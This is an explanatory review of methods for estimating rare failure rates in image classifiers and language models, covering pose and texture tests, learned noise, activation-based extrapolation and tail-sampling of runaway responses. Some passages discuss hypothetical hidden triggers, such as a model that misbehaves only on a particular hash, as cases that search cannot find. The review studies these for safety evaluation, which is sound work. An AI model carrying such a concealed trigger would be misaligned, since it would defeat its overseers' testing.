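Unlike editing a photograph, rendering a three-dimensional model can show an object from any side. Alcorn and colleagues took models of 30 objects that a car might meet, such as a school bus, and rendered them in random poses against a plain background. Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, recognised the models in 83% of ordinary views. In random poses, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. Turning an object about 8° from a pose that the classifier recognised could cause an error.

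They say the classifier misclassifies 97% of the pose space, but that figure depends on their choice of coordinates. They drew yaw, pitch and roll each uniformly from 0° to 360°, which doesn't make all orientations equally likely. Their method puts the pitch within 10° of vertical in 11% of poses, while a uniform choice among orientations would do so in only 1.5%. They also drew depth uniformly. A camera's field of view widens with distance, so the nearer half of the depth range had half the samples but only about an eighth of the space. The classifier did best on close objects, so sampling uniformly by volume would probably have lowered its accuracy below the reported 3.09%.

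None of these rules describes traffic, where overturned buses are rare. The experiment shows convincingly that the classifier had learned objects from a few familiar angles, but it doesn't measure how often a car using the classifier would make a mistake.

Leclerc and colleagues added backgrounds and surface textures to the space. When they gave objects the skin of animals such as zebras and crocodiles, accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on images that a ResNet-18 had previously classified correctly. Average accuracy in front of a grey pier was a fifth of that in front of a factory yard, so an average over backgrounds depends heavily on which ones are in the collection. Their collection came from a single website. There are also no small steps from a pier to a factory yard, so a random walk can't search the backgrounds gradually.

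Rendering introduces its own errors. The classifier recognised the rendered mug in only 13.4% of images with an easy pose and a white background, compared with 42% of real photographs of mugs, so some of the failures in harder scenes must come from the rendered mug rather than the scene. Leclerc and colleagues report that the weaknesses they found also appear in the physical world. That finding supports using renderers to find weaknesses, but failure rates could still differ a lot between rendered images and the physical world.

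### Simulators and generative models

A simulator describes a whole situation, not just an image. Uesato and colleagues point out that its great advantage is that it supplies the right answer. When a tester changes an image freely, a person may have to decide what it now shows, whereas a simulator records whether the car hit the wall. Their rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes applies only to the standing poses their generator draws and the physics their simulator computes. It doesn't account for worn joints or slippery floors unless someone has programmed them.

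A generative model can provide parameters for inputs when nobody has defined them by hand. It turns a list of random numbers, the latent variables, into a realistic image. The latent variables usually have a Gaussian distribution, so their density is easy to calculate, and a small change in them usually gives a similar image. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) tested several image classifiers in this way. Those that were more accurate on unaltered images tended to be more robust to changes in the latent variables, while robustness to ordinary pixel attacks had little effect on this.

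A failure rate measured in a generator's latent space covers the images that the generator produces, weighted by how often it produces them. Retraining the generator on different photographs would change the rate even if the classifier stayed the same. Rare scenes are a particular weakness because the generator's training data contains few examples of them. A large step in the latent space can also turn a cat into a dog, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

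### Searching for the most damaging noise

All these failure rates depend on a distribution that the tester had to choose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that testers rarely know how real disturbances vary. They propose reporting the lowest score that any distribution in an allowed set Ω can produce:

R(x) = min over ω in Ω of P(the network is right on x + ε), with ε drawn from ω

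Every distribution in Ω keeps the noise ε within a fixed radius. If Ω includes distributions that always produce the same noise, R(x) is the worst case, because the most damaging distribution puts all its probability on one failing input. The measure is therefore less strict than a worst-case test only if Ω excludes such distributions, and it isn't obvious which distributions Ω should exclude.

Their method searches among mixtures of Gaussians:

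1. A small neural network sets the weights, centres and spreads of a few Gaussians. It may use the image, the correct label, both or neither.
2. The method draws noise from this mixture in a small space, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and squeezes it into the permitted range.
3. It adds the noise to training images that the classifier gets right, then adjusts the small network to reduce the classifier's margin. The classifier itself doesn't change.
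4. After 50 passes through the training data, it draws fresh noise for the test images and counts how often the classifier is still right.

The table shows the scores for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using mixtures of seven Gaussians. All figures are percentages of the images the network classified correctly without noise.

| Noise | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
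| Learned, same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned, depends on image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| Ten-step gradient attack | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At the largest radius, noise that does not depend on the image causes errors on 27% of copies, about ten times as many as uniform noise. This is good evidence that uniform noise is a mild test.

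The estimate from Wang and colleagues is not a lower bound, although they call it conservative. Image-dependent noise includes noise that doesn't vary with the image, so its true minimum can't be higher than 73.25%. Their search gave 84.17%, which is at least 10.9 percentage points too high. They acknowledge that a limited family of mixtures gives a higher value than the ideal minimum. When they generated noise directly at full size instead of enlarging it, the label-dependent score fell from 64.88% to 36.92%. They left this version out of their main experiments because it needed a lot of computation and its training was unstable. Their main comparison uses noise that depends on both image and label, and its score of about 76% is roughly 39 points or more above the true minimum.

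The estimate also covers only noise within the radius. Of 21 networks tested on mild motion blur, 16 scored lower on it than on the learned noise. A ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, scored 34% under blur and 53% under the learned noise. The method is best seen as an extra test, stronger than standard noise but weaker than an attack.

### Reporting several distributions

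A simpler reply is to report the failure probability under several distributions. The same experiments show why the choice of distributions matters. Each score below is accuracy under a disturbance as a percentage of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with a noise radius of 16/255.

| Disturbance | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21 | 94.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28 | 92.42 |
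| Laplace noise | 95.13 | 92.23 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 83.63 | 88.02 |
| Motion blur | 73.65 | 76.45 |
| Learned noise | 76.29 | 86.84 |

Each network's scores under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise are within three points of one another, because all three disturb each pixel independently. Listing only these would make the choice of distribution seem unimportant, so a useful list needs disturbances of different kinds. ResNet18 scores higher in the first three rows and ResNet50 in the others. Adjusted for accuracy on unaltered images, ResNet50's score is higher even under uniform noise, at 86% against 85% for ResNet18.

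A list also supports more than the separate results. If a system meets disturbance i with probability wᵢ, and fails with probability Pᵢ when it does, its overall failure probability is

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

This is between the lowest and highest Pᵢ, whatever the weights. Anyone who later learns the proportions in use can calculate P without running the network again. In the disc example, an equal mix of the two distributions gives 3/8.

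The tester can sometimes add a distribution without running new tests, by reweighting the existing results with the weights from importance sampling. If the positions in the disc were sampled uniformly by area, weighting each failure at distance r by R/(2r) changes the estimate from 1/4 to 1/2, the answer for uniform distance. With thousands of pixels, the weights would usually be too uneven for this to work.

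## How are rare failures measured when the inputs are text?

Most of the assumptions that suit pixels don't hold for text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 10^187 possible prompts of 40 tokens, with no intermediate text between any two of them.

Splitting needs small steps that barely change the severity score. The smallest step in a prompt is to replace one token, but even that can reverse the meaning, as when "safe" becomes "unsafe" in a question about a drug. The score can then jump, so a random walk may have no gradual path to a failure.

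The input distribution is a bigger problem, because there is no standard distribution of prompts. Uniform and Gaussian noise are standard models of a camera's errors, though imperfect ones. A company's logs show what users have typed, but not how probable any new prompt is. A language model can assign a probability to any text, but that probability reflects the model's training data more than what its users type.

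To get around this, some researchers have kept the tokens and chosen a distribution simple enough to calculate. Others have generated prompts from continuous numbers so that the existing methods apply.

### Prompts made of independent tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took the first route. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. Each token in their prompts comes from a distribution of its own, independently of the others, so the probability of a whole prompt is a product:

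p(x) = p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_k(x_k)

The experiments used eight distributions of this kind, one of which produces strings of hexadecimal characters. The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two or four layers. Each model returns its highest-scoring token, so a given prompt always gets the same answer.

A "failure" is any prompt that makes the model return a chosen target token t. If z_i(x) is the output for token i, the severity score is

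s(x) = z_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of z_i(x)

This score resembles the one for an image classifier, except that a failure now means an unwanted answer ranks highest. The target tokens were harmless stand-ins for harmful outputs.

Wu and Hilton used models small enough to run on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution. These runs gave reference values for target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that budget, random testing has a 48% chance of finding a one-in-100,000 output at least once, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance of finding a one-in-a-billion output.

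### Two ways of searching

Two of the four methods are forms of importance sampling. The simpler one keeps the tokens independent but changes how often each appears. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each token, at each position, raises the target's output. If that estimate is g_i(v) for token v at position i, the proposal is

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) exp(g_i(v)/T)

A high temperature T leaves the distribution almost unchanged, and a low one concentrates it on the tokens that look most promising. The weights are easy to calculate because both distributions are products over positions. However, the proposal can't represent combinations of tokens. If the model outputs the target after "A B" or "C D" but not after "A D" or "C B", half the draws from a proposal that favours all four tokens will be pairs that don't produce the target.

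The other search method can represent combinations. It takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, and visits each prompt in proportion to p(x) exp(h(x)/T), where h(x) is the target's output. The constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1 is unknown, but it cancels out of the following ratio, whose averages are over the prompts the walk visits:

P = average of 1{s(x) ≥ 0} exp(−h(x)/T) / average of exp(−h(x)/T)

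The denominator depends heavily on prompts with a low output for the target, which the walk rarely visits when T is low. Raising T makes the denominator more accurate, but the walk then finds fewer failures for the numerator. If it finds none, the numerator is zero.

### Two ways of extrapolating

The other two methods don't need to find any failures. They run the model on random prompts and extrapolate from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing its answer.

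One method fits a Gaussian distribution to the gap between the target's output and the highest output, then calculates how often the gap would close. Suppose the target is behind by 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The gap closes only at six standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. This estimate is very sensitive to the fit. If the standard deviation were 2.1 instead of 2, the probability would be more than five times as high.

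Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, makes a weaker assumption. Just before its final step, each of these models has a list of 512 activations, from which it calculates the output for every token. QLD works as follows:

1. Collect the 512 activations for each of n random prompts.
2. Rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Split each list into a part *a*, along a direction that favours the target, and a remainder *b*.
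4. Combine every *a* with every *b*, which gives n² artificial lists.
5. Report the fraction of these lists for which the target wins.

With 65,536 prompts, step 4 gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the prompts used to compute the reference values. The estimate relies on *a* and *b* being independent, which whitening doesn't guarantee. Suppose the model outputs the target only if *a* is unusually large and *b* is small. If *a* is large on one prompt in 10,000 and *b* is small on half of them, QLD estimates one failure in 20,000 prompts. But if *b* is always large when *a* is, the model never fails. Running more prompts reduces the random error in QLD's estimate but not this bias.

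### Which method came out ahead?

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random testing. This ranking depends heavily on how they scored the estimates.

They used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, it is

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so an error by a given factor produces the same loss however rare the output is. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the search methods return zero whenever they fail to find the target.

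According to Parulekar and Liu, who reused the benchmark in 2026, Wu and Hilton dealt with estimates of zero by replacing every estimate P̂ with aP̂^c + b before scoring. They chose the three constants to minimise the loss. A zero therefore became b, a plausible value fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. Someone testing a real system wouldn't have those true probabilities, so the adjustment makes the search methods look more useful than they would be in practice. It does show that the methods' raw estimates contain information about which outputs are more likely.

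Parulekar and Liu dropped the adjustment and used a loss that stays finite at zero. Both search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. QLD avoided zeros but usually overestimated, especially for the rarest outputs. They also tested their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD beat it under the Itakura–Saito loss.

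A biased method can have a lower Itakura–Saito loss than one that errs in both directions. For example, a method whose estimates are always five times too high has a loss of 0.8, while one whose estimates are five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half has an average loss of 1.6. A tester who is mainly afraid of missing a danger may reasonably prefer the first method, but should then describe its output as a cautious figure and not as a best estimate.

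None of the methods is precise for a single target. Across target tokens, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the method and setting. A typical estimate is off by a factor of four at the low end of that range and by a factor of more than 1,000 at the high end. The reference values are also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. That error is small compared with those of the methods, but it makes comparisons less reliable for the rarest outputs.

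### Activations that no prompt produces

Parulekar and Liu's method requires a density for the activations. The true density is unknown, so they fitted a Student-t distribution to each whitened coordinate separately. This distribution resembles a Gaussian but produces extreme values more often. The splitting algorithm then runs on the fitted distribution. Its gradient steps keep the walkers near typical activations, and the rising levels move them towards the target.

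When Parulekar and Liu fitted a Gaussian instead of a Student-t distribution, the loss during tuning was typically about five times as high. Even with the Student-t distribution, some estimates were far too low, most visibly for the hexadecimal prompts. They traced this to the tails of the fitted distribution, not to walkers that moved too slowly. Fitting each coordinate separately also assumes that the coordinates are independent, so the method has QLD's main weakness in a different form.

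The failures also may not be real, since a walker can reach a list of 512 numbers for which the target wins even if no prompt produces that list. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation of working with activations, and it applies to QLD as well. Unlike splitting on images, splitting on activations therefore doesn't produce a failing input to check. Turning failing activations back into text requires a separate search, which may not succeed.

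### A failure that no search can find

Extrapolation is unreliable and scored worse than searching in the original comparison, but Wu and Hilton use an example to show why it is still worth pursuing. The example relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. One common hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its prompt equals one particular value. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a prompt, so every search would return an estimate of zero. But someone who understood how the model worked could still estimate the failure probability. If the hash behaves like 256 coin tosses, the probability is 1/2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

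One in 10⁷⁷ is too small to matter, but the argument also works for larger probabilities. If the model misbehaves whenever the first 30 bits of the hash are zero, the probability of failure is about one in a billion, which can be calculated without running the model. As with the planted trigger that splitting missed, the severity score doesn't indicate when an input is close to causing a failure. A search is therefore no better than random testing and needs about a billion runs to find one failure.

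I find this convincing as an argument that estimating is sometimes easier than searching.

It is weaker as a forecast about real models, because nobody has shown that trained networks contain triggers like this by accident. It also depends on the coin-toss assumption being right. QLD makes a similar independence assumption, and it overestimates when the parts of a network are not independent.

Wu and Hilton want such estimates mainly for training. Training a model to lower its estimated failure probability could work before anyone had found an input that makes it fail, whereas attack training needs such inputs. They conclude that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new estimation methods.

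### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks, where it can prove results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The networks are untrained, with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

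The method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than random testing by a factor proportional to the network's width.

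The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit in a network of width 256 exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests. With that much computation, random testing does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The new method had an error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million, and it beat every alternative tested for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

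These savings are in arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than random testing, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. A more serious limit is that training creates particular higher-order patterns in the activations, which the method doesn't track on its own. The Center hopes to supply it with "advice" that records these patterns as they form during training. The method is even further from handling text, because it needs an input distribution with a formula. For now, this work supports the idea behind the hash example, that one can estimate how likely a rare event is without finding one, but it provides no failure rate for any language model that people use.

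### Turning Gaussian numbers into prompts

The second route makes text look continuous to the sampler. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduce a method called RareTrap, which needs only a model's responses and so works on commercial models. It relies on a surrogate, a second language model that supplies the vocabulary and the geometry. Every language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. RareTrap generates a prompt in four steps:

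1. Draw a list z of 200 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate z by a rotation fixed for that position, and map the result to a point among the surrogate's embeddings.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token.
4. Join the 40 tokens into text and send it to the model under test.

The point for position i is

e_i(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_i z

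where μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings, R_i is the rotation, and Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space. The method draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed.

This divides the 200-dimensional space into flat-sided cells that each give one sequence of tokens. A prompt's probability is the total Gaussian probability of all the cells that produce it. Subset simulation can run without calculating this probability because it moves through z, where the density is known. A small step in z may leave the prompt unchanged or replace some of its tokens.

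The distribution is explicit and reproducible, but it doesn't resemble what people type, because nothing in the procedure makes the 40 tokens form a sentence. It is also biased towards the centre of the embedding space. Eshra and colleagues calculate that the average squared distance of generated points from the mean μ is only 200/E of the value for real tokens, where E is the embedding length. With E = 4,096, generated points are typically about 22% as far from the mean as real tokens are, so the nearest-token step probably favours tokens with embeddings close to the average.

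### Responses that don't stop

Eshra and colleagues measured two failures that waste computing time. The first is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The second is extreme repetition, which they score as

1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

where D₂, D₃ and D₄ are the fractions of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the response that are distinct. A score of 0.99 or more counts as a failure. For example, if only a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

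Each evaluation starts with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 cause failures, the evaluation stops and uses the fraction of prompts that failed as its estimate. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 prompts and runs subset simulation with a surviving fraction of 0.1, which takes 900 new prompts per level. The table shows the estimated failure probabilities, in percent, for eight models with downloadable weights. For each model, the surrogate was either the model itself or Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba.

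| Model | Long response, own embeddings | Long response, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition, own embeddings | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5 | 38.5 | 99.0 | 44.5 |
| Nemotron-9B | 54.5 | 0.93 | 57.5 | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0 | 16.0 | 45.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5 | 1.82 | 48.5 | 6.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.91 | 9.04 | 2.67 | 7.35 |
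| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39 | 1.63 | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

Many of these failures are common under the chosen distributions. Phi-4-reasoning failed on all 200 prompts with both surrogates. Random testing could have measured most of the other rates with similar compute. For Nemotron-9B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, 2,800 random prompts would produce about 26 long responses, enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 20%.

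Subset simulation was more useful for two commercial models released in early 2026. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting. At the medium setting, Sonnet's estimated probability of reaching 6,000 tokens was 0.023%. Each Sonnet estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would produce about one failure on average.

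The failure rates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet differ 39-fold but are not directly comparable. GPT-5.4 ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and in nearly all of its failures the hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance before any visible text appeared. For Sonnet, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. If blocked prompts never count as failures and the same share was blocked at the high setting, Sonnet's failure rate among the prompts it answered was about 0.12%, which reduces the difference to about tenfold. Both models' outputs are also partly random, so a prompt that once produced a very long response might produce a short one the next time.

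### Changing the surrogate

Nemotron-9B's estimated probability of a long response is 54.5% with its own embeddings and 0.93% with those of Qwen3-0.6B, a 59-fold difference. For Qwen3-14B, the two estimates are almost the same. For Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the estimate is higher with Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, so neither choice of embeddings consistently gives higher estimates.

Eshra and colleagues say that changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts, and therefore the quantity being measured. On their reading, neither Nemotron figure is the model's true failure rate. They describe the estimates as controlled reference measures, not predictions of how often users will see these failures, and recommend using the same surrogate when comparing models. They also say that a well-aligned model should rarely fail under any of these distributions.

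The measured failure rates depend on the surrogate, just as they depend on the coordinates in the pedestrian example. This limits what a comparison between models can show. Eshra and colleagues tested two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with two external surrogates. The models rank in the same order with both surrogates on each behaviour, but the size of the difference changes. Qwen3.8-27B is 55 times as likely as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to give a long response when the surrogate is Qwen3-0.6B, and 13 times as likely when it is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Qwen3.8-27B's repetition rate falls from 5% with one surrogate to 0.09% with the other.

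Qwen3-14B shares its vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B, while Nemotron-9B and GPT-OSS-20B use unrelated ones. A shared vocabulary may help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B's repetition estimates still differ 15-fold.

The estimate also depends on prompt length and the number of Gaussian inputs. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens cut Qwen3-14B's estimated rate of long responses from 1% to 0.09%. Raising the number of Gaussian inputs from 100 to 400 increased the estimate from 0.08% to 0.55%. Adding Gaussian inputs also moves the points further from the mean embedding, so the second test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

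The choice of map can matter more than the choice of surrogate. Eshra and colleagues compared their map with a simpler random one that ignores the layout of the embeddings, using the same 100 draws of z and each model as its own surrogate. At least half of Nemotron-9B's responses reached the length limit with their map, whereas 95% stopped within 843 tokens with the simpler one. Their map produced more severe behaviour in most of the models tested, which helps find failures but doesn't make its distribution of inputs better for measuring how common failures are.

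### Tied scores

Each cell in the Gaussian space gives a single prompt, so many values of z have exactly the same score. Different prompts can also tie, for instance when their responses have the same length. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and that RareTrap doesn't correct for them.

The bias comes from multiplying by 0.1 at every intermediate level, whatever fraction of the sample reaches it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 responses are longer than 275 tokens and another 140 are exactly 275 tokens. The 100th longest response has 275 tokens, so that becomes the level, and 200 responses meet it. The correct factor is 0.2, so multiplying by 0.1 halves the estimate. If the next level is also 275, every response already meets it, and the estimate falls tenfold when it should stay the same.

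Levels stalled in this way for Qwen3-14B when it was its own surrogate and z had only 100 numbers. In one run, the levels were 275, 275, 312, 569, 626 and then the length limit, and Eshra and colleagues give no probability for that run. None of the main results has a repeated level, but smaller ties could still have lowered those estimates. Walter's corrections for tied scores address the same problem. Multiplying by the measured fraction, as Webb and colleagues do, would remove the error in this example.

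### How far the estimates have been checked

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with random testing in four cases, two for each behaviour, with five runs of RareTrap per case. The average of the five runs was inside the 95% confidence interval from random testing in all four cases, and so were most of the individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover, and say they have not validated the method for much rarer failures.

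Some of their other results suggest that single runs can be off by a factor of about two. A response that reaches 100,000 tokens has already reached 20,000, so reaching 100,000 can't be more likely under the same distribution. Yet with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, Nemotron-9B's estimate was 0.93% for 20,000 tokens and 1.5% for 100,000. Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.39% for 20,000 tokens to 0.76% for 32,768. Either the estimates are noisy or the random map changed between runs, and in both cases reporting two decimal places overstates the precision.

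Noise of this size would not be surprising, because consecutive prompts at a level are closely related. Each is only one random-walk step from the one before, whereas Webb and colleagues took hundreds of steps between samples. As a result, 1,000 of these prompts provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

Checking the lowest Sonnet estimate, about 1 in 4,300, to within 30% would take about 48,000 random prompts, which is possible but requires a lot of computation. The same check for a probability of one in a billion would take 11 billion prompts. Wu and Hilton could do 4.3 billion runs per distribution only because their models had at most four layers, so the rarest failures have reference values only in models far smaller than the ones people use.

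## Do the estimates predict failures in use?

A failure probability applies to the distribution that produced the test inputs, and users rarely supply inputs from exactly that distribution. Eshra and colleagues gave this as a reason not to read their language-model figures as rates of failure in use. A tester who knows how far apart the two distributions are can still use an estimate to bound the failure rate in use.

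### A bound that depends on one ratio

Let p(x) be the density of the test distribution and u(x) the density in use. Suppose no input is more than R times likelier in use than in the test, so u(x) ≤ R p(x) everywhere. Then

P_use = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} u(x) dx ≤ R ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx = R × P_test

If the test gives a failure probability of one in a million and R is 1,000, the system in use fails on at most one input in 1,000. The true rate reaches this limit only if every failing input is 1,000 times more likely in use than in the test. The limit is proportional to the estimate, so if a splitting run gives an estimate that is ten times too low, the limit is also ten times too low.

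R can be infinite even when the two distributions look similar. In the Gaussian example, raising the standard deviation of the first coordinate from 1 to 1.1 raises the failure probability from 1.02 to 7.9 in a million. The ratio of the two densities grows without limit far from the centre, so the bound says nothing. A tester can repair this by setting aside a region that is very unlikely in use. If that region has probability ε in use, and R holds everywhere else, then

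P_use ≤ R × P_test + ε

Setting aside values beyond ±6 gives an R of about 21 and an ε of about 0.05 in a million. The limit is then about 21 in a million, less than three times the true value.

That calculation needs a formula for both densities, and nobody has the second one for real systems. The ratio also depends most on rare inputs, which records of past use cover worst. If a kind of input occurs in use but never in the test, R is infinite. Small differences also multiply. Suppose a colour image has 3,072 independent values, and each has a setting that is 1% more likely in use than in the test. The image that combines those settings is 1.01^3072, or about 19 trillion, times more likely in use. Outside evaluators often can't see how people use a system at all. OpenAI notes that laboratories usually can't share user conversations with independent researchers because the conversations are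 private.

### Six tests of a rare event

Reliability engineers have a version of the bound that needs no densities. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Each call on the system is a demand, and engineers can sort demands into a few classes, such as kinds of plant fault. R is then the largest ratio of a class's share of demands in use to its share of the tests.

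In the worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes. By the 3/n rule, its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, if the tests are representative of use. But only six of the tests, or 0.2%, come from the third class. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands in use, R is 51 and the upper limit on the failure probability rises to 51 in 1,000 (an exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000). Another 300 tests of the third class would bring the worst case down to about 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original limit holds for any class whose share grows by up to ten percentage points.

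An easy remedy for not knowing R is to give rare classes far more tests than their expected share. This works for a reactor because the list of classes is short and, hopefully, complete. The method also assumes that the tests within a class resemble the demands within it, which is a much bigger assumption for a camera network, where a class such as "rain at dusk" covers a huge variety of images.

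### Adding up over the operational profile

The other approach is to estimate the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in actual use, and make the test match it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this for classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate how often an input in use falls into each cell and how often the network misclassifies inputs there. Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding up the results gives the probability that the network misclassifies an input in use.

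Suppose there are only three cells. The first receives 70% of inputs and has a failure rate of one in a million, the second receives 29.9% and has a rate of ten in a million, and the third receives 0.1% and has a rate of one in 100. The total is 13.7 failures per million inputs. The third cell contributes almost three quarters of that, so the total depends mainly on how often this rare kind of input occurs. If the cell's true share is 0.3%, the total is about 34 per million.

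Real input spaces have too many cells to count. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph in half gives about 10^925 cells, nearly all of which contain no recorded images. Any practical version has to guess the profile between the recorded images or describe the images with fewer numbers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to help it handle larger input spaces.

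### A network's failure rate is not the system's

Even with a perfect estimate for the network, we would not know how often the whole machine does harm. Zhao argues that safety is a property of the whole system, which may include backup parts, fail-safes and a person watching, and that calling a network "safe" without considering these safeguards is misleading.

The estimates are in different units from failure rates in use. An emergency shutdown system has a failure probability per demand, while a system that works continuously needs a failure rate per hour. The same failure rate per image can produce very different failure rates per hour. Suppose a network processes 30 images a second and misses a pedestrian in one image in 1,000, and the car brakes unless the network misses the pedestrian five times in a row. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in a million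 years of continuous exposure to pedestrians. If the misses come in runs of ten, because a pedestrian who is hard to see in one image is hard to see in the next, the car fails to brake about 11 times per hour of exposure.

Backup sensors have the same problem. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Now suppose that both work perfectly in dry weather, but each misses one obstacle in ten in heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time. Each sensor's overall rate is still one in 1,000. But even if their misses are independent during the rain, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

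Dong and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from the system down. They start with an acceptable risk for the whole system, such as doing at least as well as a human or an older system without AI. They systematically identify what could go wrong, then use a fault tree, a diagram of which component failures combine to cause an accident, to work out how reliable each component must be. They tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, but say nobody yet has a definitive way to set such requirements for machine learning. In 2025, Zhao still listed a rigorous method for linking the component and system levels as an open problem.

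### Simulators against tracks and roads

The obvious check for driving is to compare a simulator's failure rate with that of real cars. Feng and colleagues partly did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, which a learned policy steered into dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. With the results reweighted, as in importance sampling, the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The other drivers were still a model built from recorded traffic, so the crash rate is only as realistic as that model.

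Simulation estimates are hard to check against public-road data because failures are rare, which is also why simulation was attractive. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or worse in 271 million driverless miles. Three crashes are statistically compatible with an expected number from about 0.6 to 8.8, so a simulator that predicted one crash and another that predicted eight would both pass. A simulator can also accurately predict more common events, such as hard braking or minor collisions, and still be wrong about the rare ones, which may have different causes.

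The errors don't always make a simulator look safer than the road, as the hard-to-recognise rendered mugs of Leclerc and colleagues showed.

### Forecasting the worst query

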